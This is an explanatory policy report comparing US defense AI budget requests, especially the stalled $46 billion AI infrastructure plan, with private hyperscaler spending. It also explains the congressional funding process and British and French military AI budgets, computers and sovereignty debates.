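# Defense AI Budgets Compared with Private Investment, Computing Power and Talent in Frontier AI

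## What is being compared, and why does it matter where a model is trained?

Governments and private companies both fund the development of artificial intelligence (AI), but on very different scales. In April 2026 the US Department of War asked Congress for $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure, a single line in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Congress has not enacted the request. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest $720 to $740 billion in 2026, about sixteen times the department's request, according to *Follow the CAPEX* by the technology analyst Fitzgerald (2026). The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, or about $46 billion every twenty days.

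The companies had already spent more than $515 billion of their total by the end of September, while the Pentagon's $46 billion is only a request. The $46 billion is also a multi-year investment, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, so comparing it with one year of company spending understates the gap. However, the company totals cover more than AI, which overstates the gap. Amazon's total includes its whole business, and its cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

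The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its budget documents now carry that name.

### Money, computing power and people

An advanced AI system takes money, computing power and people with rare skills. Money is the easiest of these to count, but also the easiest to miscount. For companies, the main figure is capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment but leaves out salaries and much rented computing. For a military, the main figure is what the legislature allows it to commit, and budget labels can be misleading. The $46 billion is part of a $102.5 billion section of the Pentagon's request titled "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", but $53.6 billion of that section would go to drones, defenses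 against drones, and the logistics and staff behind them. That money would buy aircraft and interceptors, which cannot be used to train a large model.

Computing power, or compute, has two common measures. A calculation is measured by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, and a data center by the number of chips it holds or the electrical power it draws. Buying computing power takes time because chips, buildings and grid connections all have waiting lists. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft recently cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Hiring many skilled people is harder still, because few researchers and engineers have run a calculation across tens of thousands of chips, and those who have can choose their employer.

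On the private side, frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, run very large data centers. The two groups overlap, since Alphabet owns both Google and Google DeepMind, and Meta trains its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing. On the government side, the Pentagon divides its AI money among the armed services and several central bodies. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) oversees data and AI, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) develops and buys drones and other autonomous systems. The Energy Department runs the government's large scientific supercomputers. Allied defense ministries have their own budgets.

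### Training, adapting and using a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameter values. A program gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word or word fragment (a token) with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes tens of thousands of chips weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. This whole computation is called the training run, and it produces a file of parameters, the model's weights, that is small enough to copy onto ordinary disks. The term research compute covers the final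 run, the many smaller experiments before it, and runs that fail.

Adapting a model means training its finished weights a little further, for instance on military manuals or intelligence reports. More loosely, it also covers connecting a model to an agency's documents and software without changing the weights. Using a model, which engineers call inference, means running it to get answers.

A rule of thumb shows how far apart these activities lie. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token, and use takes about 2. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that gives:

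| Activity | Amount of text | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training from scratch | 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Adapting | 100 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Using, for one answer | 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |

Light adaptation therefore takes about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the original training, though heavier kinds take much more. Running a model takes a lot of computation only at high volume. The model in the example would have to process 30 trillion tokens to match the computation used in its training. Popular services process more than that, which is one reason so much of the capacity that companies build serves customers.

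A military that wants its own version of a frontier model needs only a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original, if someone provides the weights or hosts an adapted copy. The Pentagon's request would fund a "strategic training core", which could refer to training models from scratch or adapting existing ones, as well as computing sites beside the military's regional commands for use in operations.

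### What the trainer controls

Developers have to test a model to learn what it can do, because they cannot tell from its weights. A larger or better training run can produce skills that earlier models lacked. Some of these are dangerous, such as finding exploitable flaws in widely used software or guiding someone through making a pathogen. The organization that trains the model is in a position to discover such a skill first, possibly months before anyone outside knows that it exists.

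Before release, the organization that trains a model decides which tests to run, whether a bad result should stop the work, and which of its staff may use the model. It also decides how well to guard the weights, which a thief could copy to get the model without paying to train it. Later it chooses whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. A government can negotiate early access or require it by law, but its inspectors still depend heavily on what the trainer shows them unless they have people and computers good enough to check for themselves.

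None of this makes either a company or a military the safer place to train a model. Rivals and investors give a company reasons to cut testing short. A military has long experience guarding secrets, but that secrecy would shut out the independent researchers who find faults. A military might also want the capabilities that a company would try to suppress.

A model can also do the most harm in a military that did not train it. Models with identical weights can draft memos or propose targets for air strikes, depending on what officers connect them to and how carefully they check the output. A military that buys a model also inherits flaws that it did not cause and may be unable to find. Where a model is trained therefore mainly affects who gets the first warning and the first choices. Responsibility for harm in use is a separate matter, and a small budget does not reduce it.

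### How research funding moved to business

In 1964 the federal government funded 67 percent of American research and development, and business funded 31 percent. By 2022 the federal share had fallen to 18 percent and the business share had risen to 75 percent. These figures come from *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), published by NCSES, the statistical office of the National Science Foundation.

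The reversal occurred because federal funding fell by about two-thirds, from 1.86 percent of gross domestic product to 0.63 percent, while business funding tripled, from 0.86 to 2.59 percent. Business has provided more funding than the federal government in every year since 1980, so the change long predates the present boom in AI.

Spending in these statistics is grouped by who paid for the work, regardless of who did it. Much of the federal money in the 1960s went to companies and universities, so the government could steer a field without employing most of the people in it. The decline in the federal share is also less steep for research alone, excluding product development. That share fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 34 percent in 2022. NCSES attributes the drop to faster growth in business funding, since federal research money rose from $78 billion to $85 billion over the period. Both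 series end before most of the current spending on AI data centers.

### From a budget request to spending

The president's budget request is a nonbinding proposal to Congress for a fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30. Agencies follow it with detailed justifications. President Trump submitted an outline for fiscal 2027 on April 3, 2026, and the Pentagon added its line-by-line figures on April 21. The request for the department totaled $1.45 trillion, 44 percent more than Congress had enacted for the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service. The $1.5 trillion figure often cited in the press also includes defense work elsewhere in the government, mainly on nuclear weapons at the Energy Department.

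Congress then normally passes two separate laws. The first, the National Defense Authorization Act, approves programs and sets policy, but the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes that it provides no money. The second, the appropriation, gives an agency budget authority, which *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022) describes as permission to enter into financial agreements that oblige the Treasury to pay. An agency may not make such agreements before the appropriation exists. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and ending debate in the Senate may take 60 of 100 votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

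After Congress appropriates money, the Pentagon signs contracts, which create obligations, and the Treasury then makes the payments, or outlays. For a large data center, the last payment may come years after the appropriation becomes law. A company's capex is closest to an outlay, while the $924 billion in future purchase commitments that Google disclosed for the end of September are more like obligations. Comparing a Pentagon request with a company's capex therefore means comparing the first step of the budget process with something close to the last.

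When the yearly appropriations bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically continues funding at the previous year's rate. A large new program gets little money from a stopgap unless Congress writes in an exception for it. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that Congress had not finished its twelve bills for fiscal 2027, that the current stopgap would lapse on December 11, and that another extension, into February or March, was the most likely outcome.

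The yearly bills provide discretionary funding. Mandatory funding comes from other laws, and most of it pays for standing programs such as Social Security. All $46 billion requested for AI infrastructure is mandatory funding. It is part of a $350 billion package that would go mainly to the defense industrial base and to new technology, "particularly for drones and artificial intelligence infrastructure", according to the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Spending Proposals in the President's 2027 Budget* (2026).

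The administration wants Congress to pass that package through reconciliation. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that tells named committees to change spending or tax law by set amounts. The committees write the changes, and the Senate can debate the resulting bill for at most 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it. Any senator can challenge provisions that have no real budgetary effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) counts 24 reconciliation laws out of 29 attempts since 1980, with an average of 148 days between resolution and enactment.

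Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, defended the use of mandatory money in April, saying it suited one-time increases and gave the department more freedom over when to commit it. Some members of Congress object to that freedom. Representative John Garamendi complained that the package came with "far too little specificity, accountability, or meaningful oversight". Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defense appropriations, told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the regular budget or in a supplemental request. The worry about detail has a precedent in the reconciliation law for fiscal 2025, which funded defense without the usual explanatory statement tying each provision to a budget account.

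The $350 billion defense package has made little progress. A reconciliation law of June 2026 gave $70 billion to immigration enforcement and border security and nothing to defense. In July the House passed a budget resolution for 2027 with room for $60 billion in mandatory defense money, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. AI data centers would have to compete for that money with munitions, critical minerals and drones. On November 12 Trump again urged Republicans to pass the full amount, but it was unclear whether enough of them would vote for it, according to *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey 2026).

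Congress can still move money that the administration requested as mandatory spending into the regular appropriations bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, summarized in *Defense, 2027*, does this with nearly $69 billion, including $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighter aircraft. That bill has not passed yet either.

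## How much does the US Defense Department spend on AI?

The Pentagon has no single AI budget. The closest figure to an official total is the $58.5 billion it requested for AI and joint command and control in fiscal 2027, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). That is 4 percent of the department's total request. Nearly four-fifths of the $58.5 billion, or $46 billion, is for AI infrastructure and depends on the stalled reconciliation bill. Without that bill, the request for AI and command software falls to between $9.6 billion and $12.5 billion, much of it for applying existing AI to military uses.

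### Why no single total exists

Congress funds the Pentagon by type of spending, with separate accounts for research, procurement, and operation and maintenance. One AI program may draw on all three. The research account might pay to develop software that spots vehicles in drone footage, the procurement account for servers to run it, and the operations account for yearly licenses and rented computing. Each account has many lines, most named after a weapon, an office or a broad field of technology. When AI is one component of a fighter aircraft or a missile defense network, the line for the whole system includes its cost without showing it separately. The department lists AI and machine learning among Special Operations Command's investments, for example, but gives no sum for them.

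Even budget lines with AI in their names are a poor guide to AI spending. The Army's three such lines, for basic research, applied research and advanced technology, totaled $68 million in 2026, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The Army requested nothing for any of them for 2027. Some of the work has likely moved to lines with other names, since the Army has probably not abandoned AI research while the department wants to become an "AI-first" organization. Some may have ended, because the Army also requested 40 percent less for applied research as a whole.

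Another part of the Defense Department's AI spending is classified. Classified programs make up $58.7 billion of the 2027 research request, about a sixth of the total, up from $37.2 billion in 2026. That sum covers all classified programs in the research accounts, so it can't be used to estimate classified AI spending. The intelligence agencies' budgets present the same problem.

The Pentagon's records of past spending are also not fully reliable. It has just failed its ninth audit and aims to have its accounts in order in 2028, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Even someone who identified every AI line in the budget might not learn exactly what the department spent on each.

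### The central AI office

Budget lines under the name of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) hold only a small part of the Pentagon's AI money. The armed services run AI programs from their own budgets. CDAO was formed from four organizations that worked together in 2021 and then merged: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's staff, and the team behind Advana, the comptroller's data analysis program. It belongs to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff above the armed services. It leads strategy for data and AI, tries to remove obstacles to their adoption, and builds shared digital infrastructure, according to HigherGov's budget database entry, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*.

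For fiscal 2025, the department requested $371.8 million for one CDAO research line, which covers developing and demonstrating systems. That was about 0.04 percent of the $862 billion the whole department received that year, though CDAO has other budget lines too. The 2027 request would add $500 million to a separate line for Alpha-1, CDAO's program of shared tools for building AI. The far larger sums for data centers are in a general equipment line of the Office of the Secretary and in the budget of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks.

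### The AI lines in the 2027 request

The Department of War divides its mandatory AI request into five lines:

| Line | Request | Type of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI infrastructure, Office of the Secretary | $29.5 billion | Procurement |
| AI infrastructure, DISA | $4.2 billion | Procurement |
| AI infrastructure, DISA | $12.3 billion | Operation and maintenance |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Research |
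| Pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | Research |
| Total | $48.9 billion | |

The first three make up the $46 billion plan the department calls its AI Arsenal. The largest would pay for hardened data centers at several sites and a first fleet of AI supercomputers and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The buildings would meet the security standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence. The department now buys GPUs ad hoc, in unconnected clusters, which it calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". For its established supercomputing program, the department requested $215 million in 2027, down from $237 million the year before and equal to less than 0.5% of the AI Arsenal plan.

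DISA's equipment line had no money in 2025 or 2026, as Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* pointed out. Reporters have put the same plan at $4.2 billion, nearly $30 billion and $46 billion because they cited different budget lines.

Only the two procurement lines, $33.7 billion together, resemble company capex. Operations money usually pays for services, rent, electricity and staff, most of which a company would record as running costs.

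The government would not own everything it pays for under the plan, which is officially called Sovereign AI Infrastructure. Contractors would own and operate some of the facilities, and the plan also includes extra commercial capacity for periods of high demand. The department intends the military to share the system with the intelligence agencies, and a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that it would support AI across the whole federal government.

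DefenseScoop also reported that the AI Arsenal money would help create a National Security Investment Fund. The two requests share a budget line, but the department lists the fund separately, at $1 billion. The fund could invest in AI hardware, among many other things, so it could also include AI spending that isn't labeled as such.

The department has said almost nothing about the $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence, except that it intends to "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The $500 million for pace-setting projects would pay for automating work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

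### How these lines fit into the $58.5 billion

The $58.5 billion total includes both mandatory and regular funding. Of this, $46 billion would go to the AI Arsenal, $6.8 billion to building AI into military systems and office work, $2.3 billion to two command systems (the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network), and $2.2 billion to research on AI techniques. The listed items add up to $57.3 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion unexplained.

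The list does not show whether the $58.5 billion includes the money for AI-enabled deterrence and pace-setting projects. If it includes both, $48.9 billion of the total, or 84 percent, depends on reconciliation, and $9.6 billion is in the regular budget. If it includes neither, $12.5 billion is in the regular budget, and the department's full request for AI and joint command is $61.4 billion.

The $58.5 billion is also an imperfect measure of AI spending. The department describes it in one chapter of the overview book as money for AI and joint command and control, and in another as investment in AI alone. Joint command and control means linking the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services, which takes ordinary networks and software as well as AI. Maven, made by Palantir, is a large part of this. The department wants more than $1.5 billion to give more of its staff access to Maven,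 according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. But the total also leaves out the software that coordinates drones, which the department counts separately.

Only the $2.2 billion is explicitly for research on AI itself. The rest would buy computers or apply existing technology, including commercial models from frontier labs, which the department's staff can use through the GenAI.mil platform. The department requested $25.7 billion for its wider science budget, 8 percent less than in 2026. This budget covers basic research, applied research and advanced technology. The department attributes the drop partly to cuts in research that it considers weak or unrelated to defense and to the 2025 reconciliation law, which let it start some work early.

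### The money for drones

The $53.6 billion drone request has five parts:

| Part | Request | What it would pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | $16.9 billion | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles |
| Defenses against drones | $14.4 billion | Interceptors and other protection for more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, container platforms and commercial transport |
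| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software and controls that let drones work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Staff, exercises and upkeep |

Collaborative autonomy, 8 percent of the total, is the only part that is mainly about AI. It is meant to let an operator state a goal, which software then turns into tasks for a group of drones. This part includes interfaces and testing as well as algorithms. The drones and interceptors in the other parts will contain some AI, but the request has no separate figure for it. Many drones fly under remote control with little AI on board.

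All $53.6 billion would go into one DAWG research budget line. That is about 237 times the $225.9 million DAWG received in 2026, and more than half of the department's request for prototypes and advanced components. The armed services, rather than DAWG, would carry out many of the programs, according to officials quoted by DefenseScoop (2026).

One of those officials defended the use of research money by saying that drone designs change within weeks, so DAWG would buy small lots of many things instead of a large lot of one. This explanation fits experimental software better than the $16.9 billion for purchases, which is about as much as the department requested to modernize all Army and Marine Corps ground combat equipment. A single research line gives the department more freedom to change what it buys, but it gives Congress less information about how the money will be spent.

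The department's wider total for drones is $74.6 billion or $74.2 billion, depending on which of its documents is used. Its overview book lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defenses against drones. These two sums already include the $53.6 billion package, so adding all three would count the package twice. Its budget slides, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), instead describe the $20.6 billion as money for other systems on top of the package, including the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (an uncrewed jet) and the MQ-25 (a refueling drone). In both versions, roughly $21 billion lies outside the package.

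### What Congress has done with the request

The AI Arsenal's prospects have followed those of the $350 billion reconciliation package. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that Senate appropriators already doubted in June that such a bill would pass. The House budget resolution in July allowed only $60 billion in defense money. In November, Representative Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen".

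Rogers left open the possibility of a smaller bill but said it would have to fill the gap that Venezuela and Iran have left in defense funding, according to Newsroom America. A $60 billion bill could not cover both the $47 billion for munitions and the $46 billion for AI infrastructure in the mandatory request. Munitions have the stronger claim after a war that used up missiles and interceptors, so a smaller bill would put the funding for data centers at risk.

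Some of the 2027 money could instead come through a separate request to pay for the Iran war. Defense officials have said this request might include weapons from the 2027 budget (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That would help missile programs more than data centers.

The regular appropriations bills are the other possible source of funding. The House committee's bill, released in June, provides $1.072 trillion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). It includes $380 million for Golden Dome, as Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026) reported. That is close to the $398 million in the regular request and far below the $17.1 billion in the mandatory request, which the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation. This suggests that the committee did not try to fund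 projects from the mandatory request through the regular bill. If it treated AI infrastructure the same way, AI infrastructure would get nothing, because the regular request included no money for it.

*How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four committees that handle defense money and policy had marked up the request by August. The Senate Appropriations Committee followed in November. It moved nearly $69 billion in mandatory requests into its regular bill, and the uses of most of that money are known. The bill provides a combined $15.1 billion for Golden Dome and the F-35, $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, which the administration had wanted to start with mandatory money, and an extra $3 billion for DAWG. If all of this counts toward the $69 billion, about $10 billion remains for everything else, less than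 a quarter of the cost of the AI Arsenal. AI data centers are not among the bill's headline priorities, though a smaller sum could still appear in its detailed funding tables.

The extra $3 billion for DAWG is only about 6 percent of the $53.6 billion request, and the Senate Appropriations Committee has spread its additional drone money across the armed services.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists $92 billion in additions to the regular request, but the bill's total is almost exactly what the administration asked for. The committee therefore had to cut a similar amount from other programs. Funding the AI Arsenal in full would have required another $46 billion in cuts.

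The committee also objects in principle to one-time money, such as reconciliation funds. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, the Republican majority argues that weapons makers expand production only when they can count on steady yearly funding, and wrote that relying on reconciliation "threatens" Golden Dome's success. Stopgap funding laws do not extend programs that reconciliation pays for. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the funds.

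These objections apply strongly to data centers. Chips age within a few years, and electricity, repairs and staff cost money every year. The AI Arsenal request includes $12.3 billion for operations, but once that ran out, the department would have to pay the running costs from its regular budget.

That budget is already under strain. An employee of Onebrief, which sells AI software to the military, has argued that such software competes with training and maintenance for operations money that the Iran war has depleted. Onebrief has a commercial interest in protecting software budgets, but Senate appropriators describe similar pressure. Their bill adds $1.7 billion to cover an expected fuel shortfall, and they warn that constant operations have enlarged the backlog of postponed equipment maintenance. The House bill would let Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut $1 billion across the department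 on the assumption that AI tools will save that much, an assumption that House Appropriations Committee Democrats call false. If reconciliation fails and the Pentagon rents computing power with money from its ordinary operations accounts, the rent will compete with fuel and repairs for funding.

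## What do US allies spend?

Britain and France have published figures for military AI that are small next to the Pentagon's. Britain's defense plan of June 2026 lists AI programs worth £300 million (around $400 million) over four years, an average of £75 million a year. France set aside about €2 billion for 2024 through 2030, an average of about €290 million a year. For 2027 alone, the Pentagon's regular request for AI and command software is at least $9.6 billion, excluding the stalled reconciliation money.

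These sums cover different things, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide. NATO's spending targets apply to defense budgets as a whole, and each ministry decides what to count as AI.

| Budget | Sum | Period | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British AI programs | £300 million | Four years from 2026/27 | AI alone, but only programs named for it |
| British targeting and network programs | £7.3 billion | The same four years | Digital systems generally |
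| UK Defence Innovation | At least £400 million | Each year | New technology generally |
| French military AI plan | About €2 billion | 2024 to 2030 | AI alone, across several agencies |
| French defense research and innovation | €2.3 billion in payments | 2026 | New technology generally |
| European Defence Fund | About €8 billion | 2021 to 2027 | Joint defense research generally |

### Britain

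The £300 million is the sum of four lines in the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan*. Taskforce RAID, which is meant to get AI tools to front-line units within months, receives £100 million. Another £100 million goes to Project FRONTIER, which provides software to support decisions at every level of secrecy, and to related work. The Army gets £80 million for AI that helps commanders, and £20 million is for sifting data from underwater surveillance. The four lines make up 0.1 percent of the £298 billion that the Prime Minister's Office announced for defense over the same period in *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026).

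The true total is higher, because the ministry expects to spend far more on AI inside other programs than on programs named for it. The largest candidates are the Digital Targeting Web (£1.8 billion), which will connect sensors to commanders and weapons, and the Digital Backbone (£5.5 billion), the networks that support it. Counting both in full would multiply the British figure by 25, but it would also count a secret cloud service, mapping tools and protection for satellite navigation as AI. The government also plans to spend over £5 billion on drones in four years but, like the Pentagon, doesn't separate spending on software from spending on the aircraft and boats.

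UK Defence Innovation, the Ministry of Defence's hub for new technology, has a budget of at least £400 million a year. It put more than £142 million into drones and defenses against them in its first year, according to Defence Online (2025).

The ministry calls computing power "a critical limiting factor" and promises more money for Project FRONTIER, but the £100 million budget line would buy little computing power. The plan could also change, because the Starmer government, which published it, has since left office.

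### France

France's figure comes from its defense ministers and has a wider scope than Britain's. In a January 2025 discussion with Bertrand Rondepierre, who directs the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, the chair of the National Assembly's defense committee gave the figure as more than €2 billion by 2030, while Rondepierre gave it as €1.8 billion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025). Rondepierre chose not to move all of the money to his agency, so many programs, including the AI for a future combat drone, stay with the DGA, the ministry's procurement arm.

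Either figure is about half a percent of the €400 billion that France planned to spend on its forces from 2024 to 2030. The AI figure predates the government's proposal to add €36 billion between 2026 and 2030 (Sénat, 2026).

The yearly figures cover defense research and innovation more broadly, including quantum technology, hypersonic weapons, robotics and space as well as AI. For 2026, the French government proposed €2.8 billion in new commitments and €2.3 billion in payments, according to a budget summary from the Sénat. Commitments are like American budget authority, and payments are like outlays.

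AMIAD is small, with 105 staff in January 2025 and a target of 300 by the end of 2026. It began work in May 2024. Rondepierre, who came from Google DeepMind, wants the ministry to build AI itself after decades of relying on contractors. AMIAD's early products included a chatbot for the ministry and a gun with aiming assistance for shooting down drones. Rondepierre told the committee that he had enough money and staff for the mission and that France had to accept working on a smaller scale than the United States or China.

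### Military and civilian machines

France owns a large AI computer, Asgard, that is reserved for defense. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange won the contract to set it up at Mont-Valérien, a military site just outside Paris. France inaugurated it in September 2025, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025). The French defense ministry describes it as the largest classified AI computer in Europe. It is unrelated to the British Army's Project ASGARD, a £370 million program for finding and striking targets.

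Asgard's network has no outside connection, so cleared engineers can train models on raw military recordings that would never be allowed in a public cloud. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* lists the likely uses: recognizing targets in radar and infrared images, identifying enemy transmitters, detecting drones by sound and radio signal, and predicting when equipment will fail. Most of these uses need specialized models much smaller than a frontier model. The article describes a "dense cluster" of AI chips but gives no count.

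Rondepierre told the committee that retraining one large language model for defense in a reasonable time would take the ministry's entire current computer. It is unclear whether he meant the machine then in use or Asgard, which was on order. In either case, the ministry could not run other experiments during the training, as frontier labs do.

Europe's other large public machines are civilian. LUMI-AI, due in Finland in 2027, will cost €388 million, shared between six countries and EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body. The French state-owned company Bull will build it, as Stanciuc reported in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (2026). The chips will come from AMD, an American company. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*, put the same contract at $450 million.

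The Alice Recoque supercomputer in France will cost more than €500 million and serve AI and science researchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Eviden unveil Europe's second exascale system*. "Exascale" means at least a billion billion calculations a second. Supercomputer rankings use high-precision arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses a faster, less precise kind, so the label is a poor measure of a machine's capacity for AI training. According to CEA, the French atomic energy commission, French, Dutch and Greek institutions back the project, and the machine combines AMD's AI chips with a processor from the European designer SiPearl.

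Military and civilian computing partly overlap. According to CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer*, AMIAD is also a partner in AI Factory France, a civilian project built around the Jean Zay research computer. A defense agency can use such a project for open research and training, but it cannot put secret recordings on a shared machine.

Even the most expensive of these machines, Alice Recoque, is small by private standards. It costs about $580 million at the exchange rate implied by the two LUMI-AI reports, while the four big hyperscalers each spent an average of about $4 billion a week in the third quarter. If one of them put two weeks of spending into a single cluster, it could buy about 14 times as many of the same chips. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of servers, cabling and cooling, Alice Recoque would have at most 12,000 chips and the company's cluster about 160,000. A different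 price would change both counts but not the ratio. Because some company spending goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, a cluster that size may take three or four weeks of spending. France's entire seven-year plan for military AI costs about as much as the four companies together spent in a day.

### Why allies do not pool their money

LUMI-AI shows that European governments can share the cost of a large computer for civilian work. Defense adds several obstacles, of which secrecy is probably the hardest to remove. Rondepierre told the committee that France still handles secret data much as it once handled paper documents locked in safes. Intelligence, tactical data and logistics records sit in separate systems with different classifications, and combining them conflicts with the ministry's own security rules. Several ministries will find it even harder to put their data on one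 machine.

Procurement rules also encourage governments to buy from national suppliers. In June 2026 France declared defense AI an essential security interest, a status that permits exceptional purchasing methods under European law. Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, said that this would cut the time for some purchases from months to weeks, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The ministry says that ordinary procurement seldom delivers speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers together. A government that uses these methods to buy quickly from a trusted company at home has less reason to wait for its neighbors to agree on a joint purchase.

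In March 2026, the British government also directed its departments to favor British AI suppliers, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, by the think tank CSIS. The defense ministry has opened a three-month route for buying software and AI; purchases previously took six and a half years on average.

National control of budgets is the remaining obstacle, since each parliament wants its money to support jobs and companies at home. At the January 2025 hearing, Frank Giletti of the National Rally party accepted European cooperation on condition that it protected French interests and industrial independence. Édouard Bénard, from a left-wing group, argued for sharing resources, particularly on chips, and called Europe's efforts modest despite the €8 billion European Defence Fund. That fund supports every kind of defense research, of which AI is only a small part.

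A newer scheme may make joint buying easier. In March 2026 Britain, Finland and the Netherlands proposed a Multilateral Defence Mechanism that would combine defense financing with joint procurement, Janes reported. Britain has promised an initial £400 million, more than all its named AI programs combined. But the mechanism is for defense in general, and funding has not been the only obstacle to allies sharing an AI computer.

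### Buying from US companies or backing domestic ones

Britain acknowledges that it relies heavily on American suppliers. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff, the UK Ministry of Defence's leaders promised to make frontier models available at all levels of classification as soon as possible, and to work with the US government to help Britain get access to American models. To limit this dependence, they want contracts that let the ministry switch between suppliers. They also want the AI Security Institute, a British government body, to explore ways to quickly test any model from any supplier.

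The ministry also has a partnership with Palantir, the American company behind Maven. The £1.5 billion often cited for the deal is investment the partnership aims to attract, according to the law firm CMS, so it does not count as British defense spending on AI.

Britain's largest fund for domestic AI developers is a civilian one, the science ministry's Sovereign AI Unit. It has £500 million to provide British companies with investment, computing power and research money. The aim is to rely less on foreign suppliers for AI that matters to security. Meanwhile, the government is seeking American models for its forces. Doing both is a reasonable hedge, because the forces want good models now and a British developer would need years to match the American ones, if it ever did.

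France has relied more on a domestic company, Mistral AI, which trains its own large language models. AMIAD and Mistral planned to sign a cooperation agreement on March 4, 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025). Thierry's *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (2026) reports that the ministry now uses the partnership to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run a robotic unit called Pendragon.

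Rondepierre told the committee that the ministry gets Mistral's expertise, while Mistral gets unusual problems, such as analyzing satellite images, and a customer that impresses other customers. He did not want Mistral to become a defense company, because that would distract it from its main business. France's support therefore depends on Mistral doing well commercially, and the defense ministry's AI budget alone could not sustain the company.

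### Is a sovereign model worth the money?

A sovereign model is one that a country can run and change without another country's permission. Rondepierre's main argument for having the skills to build one was that foreign developers might stop releasing their models openly, and France would then need people who could continue the work without them. He also wanted experts who could inspect foreign products for hidden flaws before the forces used them, and he saw nuclear deterrence as the clearest example of work that the state must keep under its own control. The British letter partly supports his main argument, because if one of the closest US allies needs the US government's help to get American frontier models, no ally can take access for granted.

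A country that controls its own software still depends on foreign hardware. Rondepierre acknowledged that Nvidia had a near-monopoly on AI chips and that France had to buy from it. Alice Recoque and LUMI-AI will instead use chips from AMD, another non-European supplier. Vautrin's ministry speaks of controlling the dependencies it accepts, which is a more modest aim than ending them.

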